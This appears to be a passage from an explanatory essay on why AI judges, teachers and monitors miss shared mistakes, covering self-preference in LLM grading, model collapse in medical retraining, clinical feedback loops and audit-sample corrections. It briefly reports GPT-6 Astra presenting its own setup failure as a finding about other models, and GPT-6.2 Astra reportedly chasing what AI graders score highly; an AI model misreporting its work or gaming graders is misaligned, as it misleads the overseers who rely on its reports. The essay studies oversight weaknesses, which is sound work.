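The same shortcut is tempting when two language models grade a set of answers, because a person can read only the answers that the models grade differently. The more often the two models make the same mistakes, the more errors the person will miss.

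### Measuring whether language models make the same mistakes

A simple program can check a multiple-choice answer, but it can't reliably match a free-text answer to a key. Popular leaderboards therefore use a language model as a judge, and many leave that model out of the rankings to avoid favoritism. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether leaving it out is enough to prevent favoritism.

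They first needed a measure of how alike two models are. Raw agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for accuracy but counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different. Goel and colleagues fixed this with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option:

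observed agreement = average over questions of Σᵢ p₁(i)p₂(i)

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance)

Here p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities the two models give to option i, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. If k varies between questions, the formula uses the average of 1/(k − 1). A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as two independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum.

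Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with complete confidence. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10, and they choose the same wrong option on 8 of those 10. Observed agreement is 0.78 and chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653, so CAPA is 0.127/0.347, or 0.37. If they had chosen different wrong options on all 10, CAPA would be 0.13. Error consistency would be 0.375 in both cases.

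### Judges favor models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard problems in 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each of the 39 models was and how closely it resembled each judge.

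All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% versus 41%).

Some of that correlation is legitimate, because a capable judge will resemble other capable models, which deserve high marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for each. Similarity therefore accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy left unexplained. The judge with the lowest correlation, Llama-3.3-70B, was one of the largest.

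The control is imperfect because it measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the judges marked free-text answers. If a model does better without options than its multiple-choice score suggests, some of the apparent bias could reflect better answers.

The word "favor" may also overstate what is happening. A judge without an answer key has to compare each answer with the one it would have given. If the judge and the model make the same mistake, the judge will mark the wrong answer correct, even without any preference for similar models. This is the covariance term from the sensitivity formula, with the judge as the reference standard. Removing the judge's own model from a leaderboard eliminates only the most extreme case of shared error.

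Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation they found doesn't establish causation. Establishing causation would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, which no one yet knows how to do. Their measure also works only where answers can be compared exactly, so it can't detect whether two models make the same mistakes in an essay or a critique.

### Learning more from an unlike teacher

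Similarity also affects training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues with smaller, openly available models. Four teacher models with 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled examples from 15 language tasks for three successors with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The successors started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, and their teachers, which had already trained on the tasks, averaged 79.2%. Training on the teachers' labels raised the successors to 82.5%, while training on correct labels gave 86.3%. The less a successor initially resembled its teacher on a task, the more it gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for differences in accuracy reduced the correlation to −0.35, which was still significant.

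Burns and colleagues explained such gains as the teacher's labels bringing out what the successor had already partly learned. Goel and colleagues looked for a second source of the gains by comparing each teacher with a version of the successor trained on correct labels. On test questions that the teacher got wrong and this version got right, the successor trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, which fits the original explanation. On questions that the teacher got right and this version got wrong, it was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to things the teacher had learned and the successor had not. Some of these correct answers may be due to chance, since two training runs of the same model rarely get exactly the same questions wrong.

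A successor that could combine everything its teacher knew with everything it could learn from correct labels would be 89.2% accurate. With that as the ceiling, the training closed only a third of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling, instead of nearly half. These results give another reason to use a teacher with a different base model, in addition to the one from the experiments on subliminal learning.

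### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

It may be getting harder to find a judge or teacher that differs from the model being judged or taught. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then measured each model's average CAPA with models in its group from other developers, so that one company's habits couldn't explain the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard.

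Harder questions don't seem to explain the trend, because similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing the network's design may not be enough to make models differ. If the trend continues, each model added to a panel of judges will help less, just as extra radiologists don't help when they all follow the same AI.

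Errors in the benchmarks could produce part of this trend. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, two models that answer every question correctly will each score 95%, and their apparent mistakes will match exactly, giving a CAPA of 1. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so wrong official answers account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. The trend also may not hold for today's strongest models, because the 130 models predate the paper.

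### When a judge marks its own work

The judge and the judged model are most similar when a model judges its own output. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews several possible reasons why models tend to choose their own work. The work may be better, although the preference persists after researchers account for quality, and it extends to the work of models from the same family. Models may also prefer familiar text. Or a model may treat a certain style as good and write in it, in which case it would prefer anyone's text in that style.

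These explanations call for different remedies. Keeping a judge from grading its own output would solve the problem if the judge favors writing it recognizes as its own, but a judge that prefers a certain style would still reward other models that write the same way.

A stronger judge may not solve the problem. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). In Goel and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the larger judges from the Qwen and Llama families were less influenced by similarity than the smallest ones. The two studies measure different things, and a judge could get better at spotting wrong answers while still preferring its own style.

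Researchers need an opinion from outside the models to tell bias from good judgment. At the research group Epoch AI, staff provide one by grading models on tasks from their own work, using the standards they apply to human employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge prone to the same mistake would accept that finding.

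None of the six models in Epoch AI's November 2026 follow-up met the standard for employees. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* also reports that the models preferred their own output to human work that Epoch AI's staff graded higher. If those grades are right, higher quality can't explain the preference. The grades may reflect the staff's house style, but a developer who relied on the models' verdicts would have discarded the work that the staff considered better.

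However, a judge that prefers AI writing isn't always wrong. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a Harvard working paper that compared AI-written reviews of unpublished research with reviews by well-paid experts. Both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI's reviews in the large majority of cases. The AI judge's verdict alone would have been weak evidence, since self-preference could have produced it.

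If developers also use judges to supply the reward in training, a model can learn to produce whatever the judges score highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at "going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but a judge closely related to the model would be poorly suited to detect such a failure.

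### Judging research proposals

Judges are hardest to check on questions that have no answer key, such as which of two research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this task, using proposals for AI safety research. Two of its three authors work at Anthropic, one of the developers that may want models to take over some of this research.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5, and four researchers read each proposal. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

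At first, the researchers agreed hardly more often than chance. A preference based on one researcher's initial scores matched those of the others 53% of the time. Preferences held with strong confidence after discussion matched those of researchers who had not taken part in that discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues built the test from confident preferences whose two scores differed by at least 2 points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

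The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst agreed about 41% of the time. With so few pairs, a score must be about 10 points away from 50% to be unlikely to come from guessing, and only Fable 5 met that threshold, narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Experts can be wrong, so a model's agreement with them doesn't directly measure how often it is right. If every expert is equally reliable and their mistakes are independent, each must pick the better proposal about 87% of the time to produce 77% agreement, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would then score 87% on this test, and Fable 5's 60% would mean that it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. If the experts share mistaken ideas about what works, the labels are less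 reliable than this, and a model could lose points for picking the better proposal.

The researchers also worked quickly, with 150 minutes to read and discuss every 15 proposals, or 10 minutes per proposal. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the people nor the models enough resources to form a considered opinion. Better-informed experts might have chosen differently, and their labels might have been easier or harder for the models to match.

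Self-preference can't explain the low scores, because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to.

The evidence for the second fault shows a good way to use a model's explanations. The models gave short written reasons for their choices. The question appeared to have driven the choice in 42% of the reasons given for pairs that answered the same question, compared with 5% for pairs that answered different questions. Stated reasons can be false, so Baig and colleagues tested whether the question was driving the choices by removing it from the prompt. The models' accuracy then rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that answered the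 same question.

Models look much better when experiments determine the right answer. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had 20 models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems and a separate coding model run the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best human attempt with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

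This makes it less likely that the low scores on *TASTE* come from a general inability to think about research. Choosing a proposal before anyone has tried it may be a separate skill, or the experts' preferences may be a poor guide to which research succeeds. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Gwern sees serious problems with TasteVal. It also gives every model a fixed problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on.

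## What builds up over repeated rounds of retraining

A model trained on another model's labels can go on to label data for the next one, so a small loss in one round can grow over several. Developers may train each model directly on the outputs of earlier ones. A model can also affect later labels indirectly, for example when doctors act on its predictions and so change the hospital records from which developers take those labels. The indirect effect is harder to notice because developers may believe the new labels come from people.

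Medicine had this problem before AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed patients shape the understanding of a disease, which then shapes future diagnoses. If doctors tend to miss one form of the disease, researchers see few examples of it, and later doctors don't learn to look for it.

### A simple model of the loss

Suppose a disease has an atypical form, and let x be the share of atypical cases that a training set labels correctly. In each round, people who haven't seen any model's output label a fraction a of the cases and detect a fraction h of the atypical ones. The latest model labels the remaining cases. Its detection rate for atypical cases is k times the share that its own training set labelled correctly. The share in the next training set is then

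next x = a·h + (1 − a)·k·x

Let h be 0.6 and k be 0.7, and suppose people label the whole first training set, so x starts at 0.60. If they label nothing after that, x falls to 0.42, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.14 over four rounds and continues towards zero. If they label a quarter of the cases in every round, x settles at

a·h/(1 − (1 − a)·k) = 0.15/0.475 ≈ 0.32

A steady supply of independent labels therefore stops the decline, but at about half the level that people achieve alone. To keep x at 0.50, people would have to label 60% of the cases in every round. If they detected only 30% of atypical cases, x would settle near 0.16.

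In practice, k varies. A successor that corrects its teacher's errors has a k above 1, so x can rise without new human labels. But a successor that gives all atypical cases their most common label will find all of them if x is above 0.5 and none if x is below 0.5, so a training set with x at 0.32 is no better for it than one with x at zero. The equation also leaves out false alarms, which can build up in the same way.

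### Training each model on the last one's reports

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested the case in which *a* is zero. They first trained a model on radiologists' reports to write reports for 9,781 chest X-rays. The model then wrote a new report for each X-ray, and the next model trained only on those reports. They repeated this until four generations had trained on model-written reports. The X-rays stayed real throughout and each generation started from the same base model, so any damage had to come from the reports.

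By the fourth generation, the reports' vocabulary had shrunk from 8,186 words to 94, and the share of unique reports had fallen from 96.2% to 0.9%. Average sensitivity for five serious findings fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed serious disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

Using real X-rays didn't prevent this, because training rewarded each model for matching the previous model's report, whatever the X-ray showed. If those reports rarely mention fluid around the lungs, a model that mentions it will usually receive less reward.

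The loss probably sped up because the software that generated the models' text searched for the most probable wording, which favors stock phrases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) warns that settings which avoid unlikely words remove rare cases from the next training set. The software also kept every report between 80 and 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), so their steady average length did not show that they were still informative.

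Some of the paper's figures conflict:

- **Pneumothorax.** He and colleagues report that detection fell from 82% to 30%, but also that the share of X-rays on which the model reported a pneumothorax rose from 34.2% to 95.2%.
- **Safety score.** They describe a 70% drop in a combined safety score, but the scores they list, 0.843 and 0.381, give a drop of 55%.
- **Normal reports.** The share of X-rays that the first model called normal is 60% in one place and 40.1% in another.

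The fourth generation also called 95.2% of X-rays normal, the same figure as for pneumothorax. The counting software may have counted "no pneumothorax" as a pneumothorax. The 40.3% false reassurance rate is also unclear. It seems too low to be the share of diseased X-rays that got a reassuring report if 95% of all reports called the X-ray normal, though it could be the share of all reports. These conflicts make the exact numbers unreliable, but the loss of findings and the repetitive wording point to severe damage.

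Models can lose clinical terms even as their vocabulary grows. When He and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on radiology reports without images, mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample they checked by the fourth generation. When they trained the larger Qwen3-8B on 1,000 eye-clinic notes, terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common, even though the vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456. Much of the new vocabulary had nothing to do with eyes, so a developer who used vocabulary size to check for damage would have thought the notes were improving.

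Two physicians also edited 100 model-written hospital discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable, without knowing which generation had written them. They changed 56.8% of the text from a model trained on real summaries, so even that model's output needed heavy editing. They changed 65.4% of the text from the next generation and an average of 87.6% for the two generations after that.

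The experiment by He and colleagues doesn't show that human review fails in practice, though they conclude that it does because fluent text can get past a hurried reader. The physicians were told to fix the summaries, and they rewrote most of the worst ones. The study didn't test reviewers under time pressure, and physicians didn't review the X-ray reports, where the main fault was omission.

### What slowed the damage

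He et al. tested three remedies, each over four rounds, on reports written by GPT-2. They added real reports to each training set, increased the number of model-written reports, or filtered the reports by quality. The table gives each final model's perplexity on real reports, which measures how badly it predicts their wording. The model trained only on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4.

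| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 5,000 model-written reports | 211.5 |
| Model-written reports, increasing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
| 25% real reports | 8.2 |
| 25% real reports, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real reports | 6.8 |
| 75% real reports | 6.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 25% of real reports. Adding more model-written reports didn't help. He and colleagues argue that it made the damage worse, but the 211.5 figure has a standard deviation of 209, so the difference could be due to chance.

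The filter kept the model-written reports most similar to real ones and favored unusual reports among the real ones. It hardly changed perplexity, but the final model used 93 different words instead of 43. Some of that gain may come from the choice of unusual real reports. Mixing in real reports also looks less helpful when measured by vocabulary than by perplexity, since the unfiltered mixture with 25% real reports ended with 43 words, compared with 62 when all the reports were model-written.

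Real data did less to correct a drift in the mix of patients shown in model-made X-rays. In a separate experiment with an image generator, the share of images that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70% over four generations. Ages also became less varied, and using real images for a quarter of the training data didn't reduce that distortion.

All these experiments are close to a worst case. Nobody corrected the reports between rounds, and in the main experiment no human-written reports entered the training data after the first round. He et al. acknowledge that contamination in real hospitals may be more gradual.

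### The dispute over model collapse

Researchers call this kind of decline "model collapse." They mostly study it in generative models, which produce text or images, and they disagree about how serious it is.

When model output replaces real data, rare cases can disappear by chance alone. If a condition appears in 1 of every 1,000 reports, a model that reproduces this rate exactly still has a 37% chance of leaving it out of a new set of 1,000 reports. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the condition to learn from, and later models can't bring it back. A preference for common wording speeds up this loss, because each model produces rare cases less often than they appeared in its training data.

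Keeping the real data prevents this permanent loss, since every new model can still learn from the original examples. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Kazdan and colleagues showing that, under certain conditions, a model's error doesn't grow without limit if developers accumulate model-made data alongside the real data instead of replacing the real data.

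Some of those researchers also object that collapse is too slow to matter, because in theory a model's outputs usually lose all their variety only after an extremely large number of rounds. Shi and colleagues reply that the quality and diversity of generated images deteriorate much sooner. When they repeatedly trained image generators on their predecessors' output, the models shifted from producing new images to copying their training images. Larger training sets delayed this shift, and choosing a more varied subset of the available images slowed it. Both sides can be right, because a model can become useless long before its outputs are all the same.

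The effect of retraining also depends on the type of data. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, retrained image generators on their own outputs. Images of handwritten digits became repetitive but stayed recognizable, while photographs of five kinds of object lost most of their recognizable content within five rounds. Chest X-rays all look broadly alike, but the signs of disease in them are varied and often faint, so the result with digits gives little reason to expect that those signs would survive retraining.

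Xie and Hu write that collapse is "inevitable" when training uses only synthetic data, and that researchers generally consider it irreversible. The first claim fits the replacement experiments, but "irreversible" is too strong when a developer has kept the original data. In He and colleagues' experiment, every generation started from the same base model, so the damage came from the model-generated reports used to train it. Training that base model on the radiologists' reports again would have undone the damage.

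Accumulation protects less against a systematic omission than against chance losses. In the atypical disease example, h is 0.6 and k is 0.7. Suppose a developer keeps all earlier labels and adds an equal-sized batch of model-labelled cases in each round. The table compares the share of atypical cases labelled correctly under this policy with the two shares from the equation.

| Round | Replace every label with the latest model's | Keep old labels and add model-made ones | Replace every label, with people labelling a quarter |
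|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Over a few rounds, keeping the old labels works best. But the human labels make up a shrinking share of the training set, so the decline never stops. Over many rounds, the developer has to get new independent labels or give the old ones more weight.

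Verification can help by removing errors before they enter the next round. Suppose that after one round the model labels 42 of 100 atypical cases correctly and misses 58. If a checker finds half of the misses and corrects them, the share labelled correctly rises to 71%. If it deletes them instead, the share rises to 42 of 71, or 59%. Either result at least roughly makes up for the round's loss. A checker that misses the same cases as the model finds none of the 58, so the share stays at 42%.

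### How far this applies to labels and explanations

A model that labels real images can mislabel atypical cases, but the images stay in the data, and a radiologist who looks at them later can correct the labels. When a language model writes imaginary patient notes, a rare disease can vanish from the data altogether. The chance losses behind much of the theory of collapse are therefore less of a threat to labels, but systematic omissions remain a threat. The X-ray report experiment by He and colleagues is the closest to labelling, because the images were real and only the descriptions came from models.

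*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) provides more direct evidence from image classification and text generation systems that learn from their own recorded outputs. Biases grew less when a model's outputs behaved like samples from its training data. In the earlier invented example, the teacher found only 20% of atypical cases, and its successor found none because it always gave the most likely label. If the successor had assigned labels at random in proportion to its probabilities, it would have found about 20% again. This would keep the bias from growing but wouldn't correct it, and random labels would be a poor way to diagnose patients. Storing the probabilities as training labels would preserve the same information without the randomness.

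Masks made from heat maps fall somewhere between labels and generated text, because the film is real but each new network learns the shape and position of disease from the previous network's outlines. If every network trims the faint edge of an effusion, the outlines could shrink from round to round. None of these studies trained networks on masks over several generations, so there is no measured rate of shrinkage.

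Written rationales are generated text, so the evidence on collapse applies to them more directly. A warning or an unusual line of argument that appears in few rationales could disappear after several rounds, even if the remaining rationales are all sound. STaR uses an answer key to keep only rationales that end in the right answer, which gives some protection but can't restore an argument that models have stopped writing.

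### When a deployed model changes the records

Developers can't always avoid these problems by leaving a deployed model unchanged. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) note that a model's performance can drop substantially as patients and their surroundings change, and that updating it may bring new risks. One of those risks is that the model has already influenced the data used to update it.

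Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated repeated retraining with records of 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom died. In their hypothetical example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Doctors who trust the prediction switch from treatment to comfort care, the patient dies, and the record makes the prediction look correct. The next version of the model is trained on that record.

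Suppose a model predicts which of 1,000 patients will die, and 100 of them would die with normal care. It flags 60 of those 100 and 180 of the 900 who would survive. If doctors follow every prediction and all the flagged patients die, the records show 280 deaths, of which the model flagged 240. Its apparent sensitivity is 86%, although it would have been 60% if doctors had ignored it. The records contain no false alarms, because the 180 flagged patients who would have survived with normal care also died.

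In the simulations with full trust, the true false positive rate kept rising with repeated updates. For one type of model, the AUROC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, even as it predicted death for more of them. Partial trust slowed the rise. Adam and colleagues suggest that a sudden improvement in sensitivity after a model enters use may be a sign of this feedback. They call their study a worst-case analysis because doctors would rarely follow every prediction and a false prediction would not always lead to a death.

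Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) found in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones if developers kept all the earlier data, but significantly more if they kept only recent data. This matches the evidence on model collapse, because the old records dilute the altered ones. More flexible models also deteriorated faster when the false positive rate was high, since they could fit the altered labels more closely.

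The researchers tried three methods for finding altered labels in a set of credit records, and none did better than chance. Leaving out every case the model had flagged worked best in the simulations, but it also removes the correctly flagged cases. Fixing a random half of the model's errors worked better than choosing a cutoff that produced half as many errors, which suggests that even incomplete checking by people can help if it covers all kinds of errors.

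A model's correct predictions can also damage future labels. If a model correctly predicts that a patient is likely to die and treatment saves the patient, the record pairs very dangerous signs with survival. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated this using data on 130,000 patients. In one test, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted. After a single retraining, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 and AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74, and performance then roughly levelled off. Prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop, because the simulation also turned 1% of the correct predictions of survival into deaths, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because the model predicted they would survive.

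According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published version of the study reports that models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining. Using one model can also damage the labels for another. After doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury, a new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death.

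In radiology, a model can change the labels without changing what happens to the patient. If a radiologist accepts a false AI mark or overlooks a fracture that the AI missed, the mistake goes into the report, and software later extracts it as a human label. The developer would count that report in a, the equation's share of fresh independent labels, even though it partly repeats the model's own answer. A hospital's radiologists could therefore write every report and still produce few independent labels.

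No field study appears to have followed a radiology model through several rounds of retraining on reports its own output influenced. The closest evidence comes from hospital wards. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, examined CHARTwatch, a system that has warned of deteriorating patients at a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining.

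The clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and the simulation that best represented the hospital assumed that doctors prevented deterioration in about 10% of the relevant cases. Each retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2%, much less than in Vaid and colleagues' example, but the effect added up over time. The study used doctors' real responses but simulated the retraining, so it can't show how a retrained CHARTwatch would have performed on the wards.

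Measuring that would be difficult even if the hospital did retrain the system. *Validation is not enough* points out that a warning that leads to earlier treatment can change the outcome researchers later use to check the model. The outcome may also take weeks or months to appear, and by then the next version may already be in use.

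## Safeguards that bring in independent evidence

A developer can break these loops only by adding information that the teacher didn't have. That information might come from a different kind of test, people who haven't seen the model's answer, or a model that makes different mistakes. Each of these sources costs more than reusing the teacher's labels, and each can fail without changing the scores that developers usually watch.

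### Evidence from outside the image

A CT scan shows much that an X-ray can't, so Gipson, Tang and colleagues (2022) used CT reports to test an AI at an Australian trauma center in *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*. They compared the AI's findings and the radiologists' original X-ray reports with the CT reports for 1,404 injured patients who had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan within 24 hours. The AI had learned from more than 500,000 X-rays, each labelled by three radiologists.

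CT showed a pneumothorax in 172 patients. The radiologists had reported 33% of these from the X-ray, and the AI detected 39%. A meta-analysis of ten earlier studies had put the sensitivity of such software at 70%. Gipson and colleagues think differences in method explain the gap, since most earlier studies judged the software against experts' readings of the same X-ray. Their counts support this. The AI flagged about 46 of the 65 X-rays on which radiologists had reported a pneumothorax, so scoring it against those reports would also have given a sensitivity of about 70%.

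CT is better for testing a network than for labeling its training data. If a pneumothorax is too small to show on the X-ray, a network trained to label the film "positive" can only learn to guess from other features, such as a broken rib. The CT labels in this study were also imperfect, because they came from routine reports, which can leave findings out, and the same doctor may sometimes have reported both scans. The method also covers only patients whose doctors ordered a CT.

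Biopsies have a similar problem, because doctors mostly perform them on patients who already look ill. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and a model flags 80 of them. All 80 have a biopsy, but only 5 of the other 20 do. The records then show 85 cancers, and the model's sensitivity appears to be 94% instead of 80%. Waiting to see who becomes ill would reveal the other 15, but it can take years, and some of the cancers found by then will have developed after the model made its prediction.

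For language models, the closest equivalent is a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Software can run the code a model wrote, and researchers can carry out the experiment it proposed, as Sherburn did in *TasteVal*. Researchers can also plant a bug in a program and check whether a model's critique mentions it, as they did with planted hints to test rationales. But a model that catches every planted bug may still miss kinds of bugs that researchers didn't think to plant.

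Some questions, such as whether a business decision was wise, can't be settled by a test like a scan. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on tasks that European executives face, therefore relies on human experts. It cautions that another group of experts would produce different scores. Newer models also become harder to add to the comparison as the original experts become unavailable.

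### A blinded audit sample

When human judgment is the best evidence available, an audit sample keeps that judgment independent of the model, as long as the cases are chosen at random and the people labelling them can't see the model's output.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, show why the second condition matters. They gave crowdworkers a labelling task with several plausible answers and showed some of the workers a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made the workers more confident but not faster, and many adopted the suggested answers. When the researchers used the resulting labels to evaluate language models, the models' scores rose significantly.

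Random selection can catch the shared mistakes that discrepant analysis never rechecks, but finding rare failures this way requires checking many cases. If a model fails on a kind of case that makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no such cases. A developer can sample more heavily from groups where failures seem likely and adjust the totals afterwards, but this helps only with groups that someone already suspects.

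### Correcting a judge's score

An audit sample can also correct a score that a model produced for a much larger set. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems instead either treat a judge model's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times.

Suppose a language model judges 100,000 rationales and flags 6% as flawed. Experts read a random 2,000 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts and find 186 flawed. The judge flagged 93 of those 186, for a sensitivity of 50%. It also flagged 37 of the 1,814 sound rationales, for a specificity of 98%.

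The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses these two rates:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.06 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.04/0.48, or 8.3%. The formula works because the judge's flags include both the flawed rationales it caught and the sound ones it flagged by mistake.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach:

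true rate = model's average + average of (human label − model label) in the audit sample

The experts flagged 186 rationales in the sample and the judge flagged 130. The difference is 56 out of 2,000, or 2.8 percentage points, so the estimate is 8.8%. The method requires no assumptions about how the model works or how good it is.

The two estimates differ because chance affects them differently. The 95% margin of error is about 1.8 points for Rogan-Gladen and 1.1 points for prediction-powered inference. The experts' labels alone give 9.3%, with a margin of 1.3 points, so in this example the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge than by using Rogan-Gladen.

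That can happen with real judges too. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied Rogan-Gladen to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correction removed most of the bias from the estimated win rates of six models. But none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% to meet this requirement, even in the most favorable case. On an easier benchmark, one of the judges met it.

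Prediction-powered inference can do worse than using the human labels alone when the model's predictions are poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions less weight when they are less informative.

Rogan-Gladen still works if flawed rationales are more common in the audit sample than in the full set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference requires both sets to be drawn from the same source in the same way. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds that the model, here the judge, must be independent of the audit data. If the developer has trained the judge on the audit cases, it will probably make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

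Developers need to measure a judge's error rates again for each new model, because the rates can differ between models. Suppose a successor's rationales are flawed 12% of the time, and the judge catches only a quarter of these flaws because it has the same blind spots. The judge will flag about 4.8% of the rationales, and the Rogan-Gladen correction, using the old error rates, will give an estimate of 5.8%. The successor will seem better than the previous model, at 8.3%, when it is actually worse.

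Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind. When two models were compared on biology questions, correcting both with the same error rates gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on one model's answers but only 1.09 on the other's, where guessing would give 1.00. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing them, but this takes much of the labor that sharing was meant to save.

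### Why model-made audit labels defeat both corrections

Both methods rely only on the audit labels to detect the judge's mistakes. If those labels partly repeat the judge's verdicts, the corrections shrink. In the second row of the table, the experts see the judge's verdicts and follow the wrong ones about half the time.

| Source of the audit labels | Labelled flawed, out of 2,000 | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered |
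|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who haven't seen the verdicts | 186 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Experts who have seen the verdicts | 158 | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| The judge itself | 130 | 6.0% | 6.0% |

In the last row, the judge appears perfect, so neither method changes anything. A larger audit sample would make the wrong answers look more precise without correcting them.

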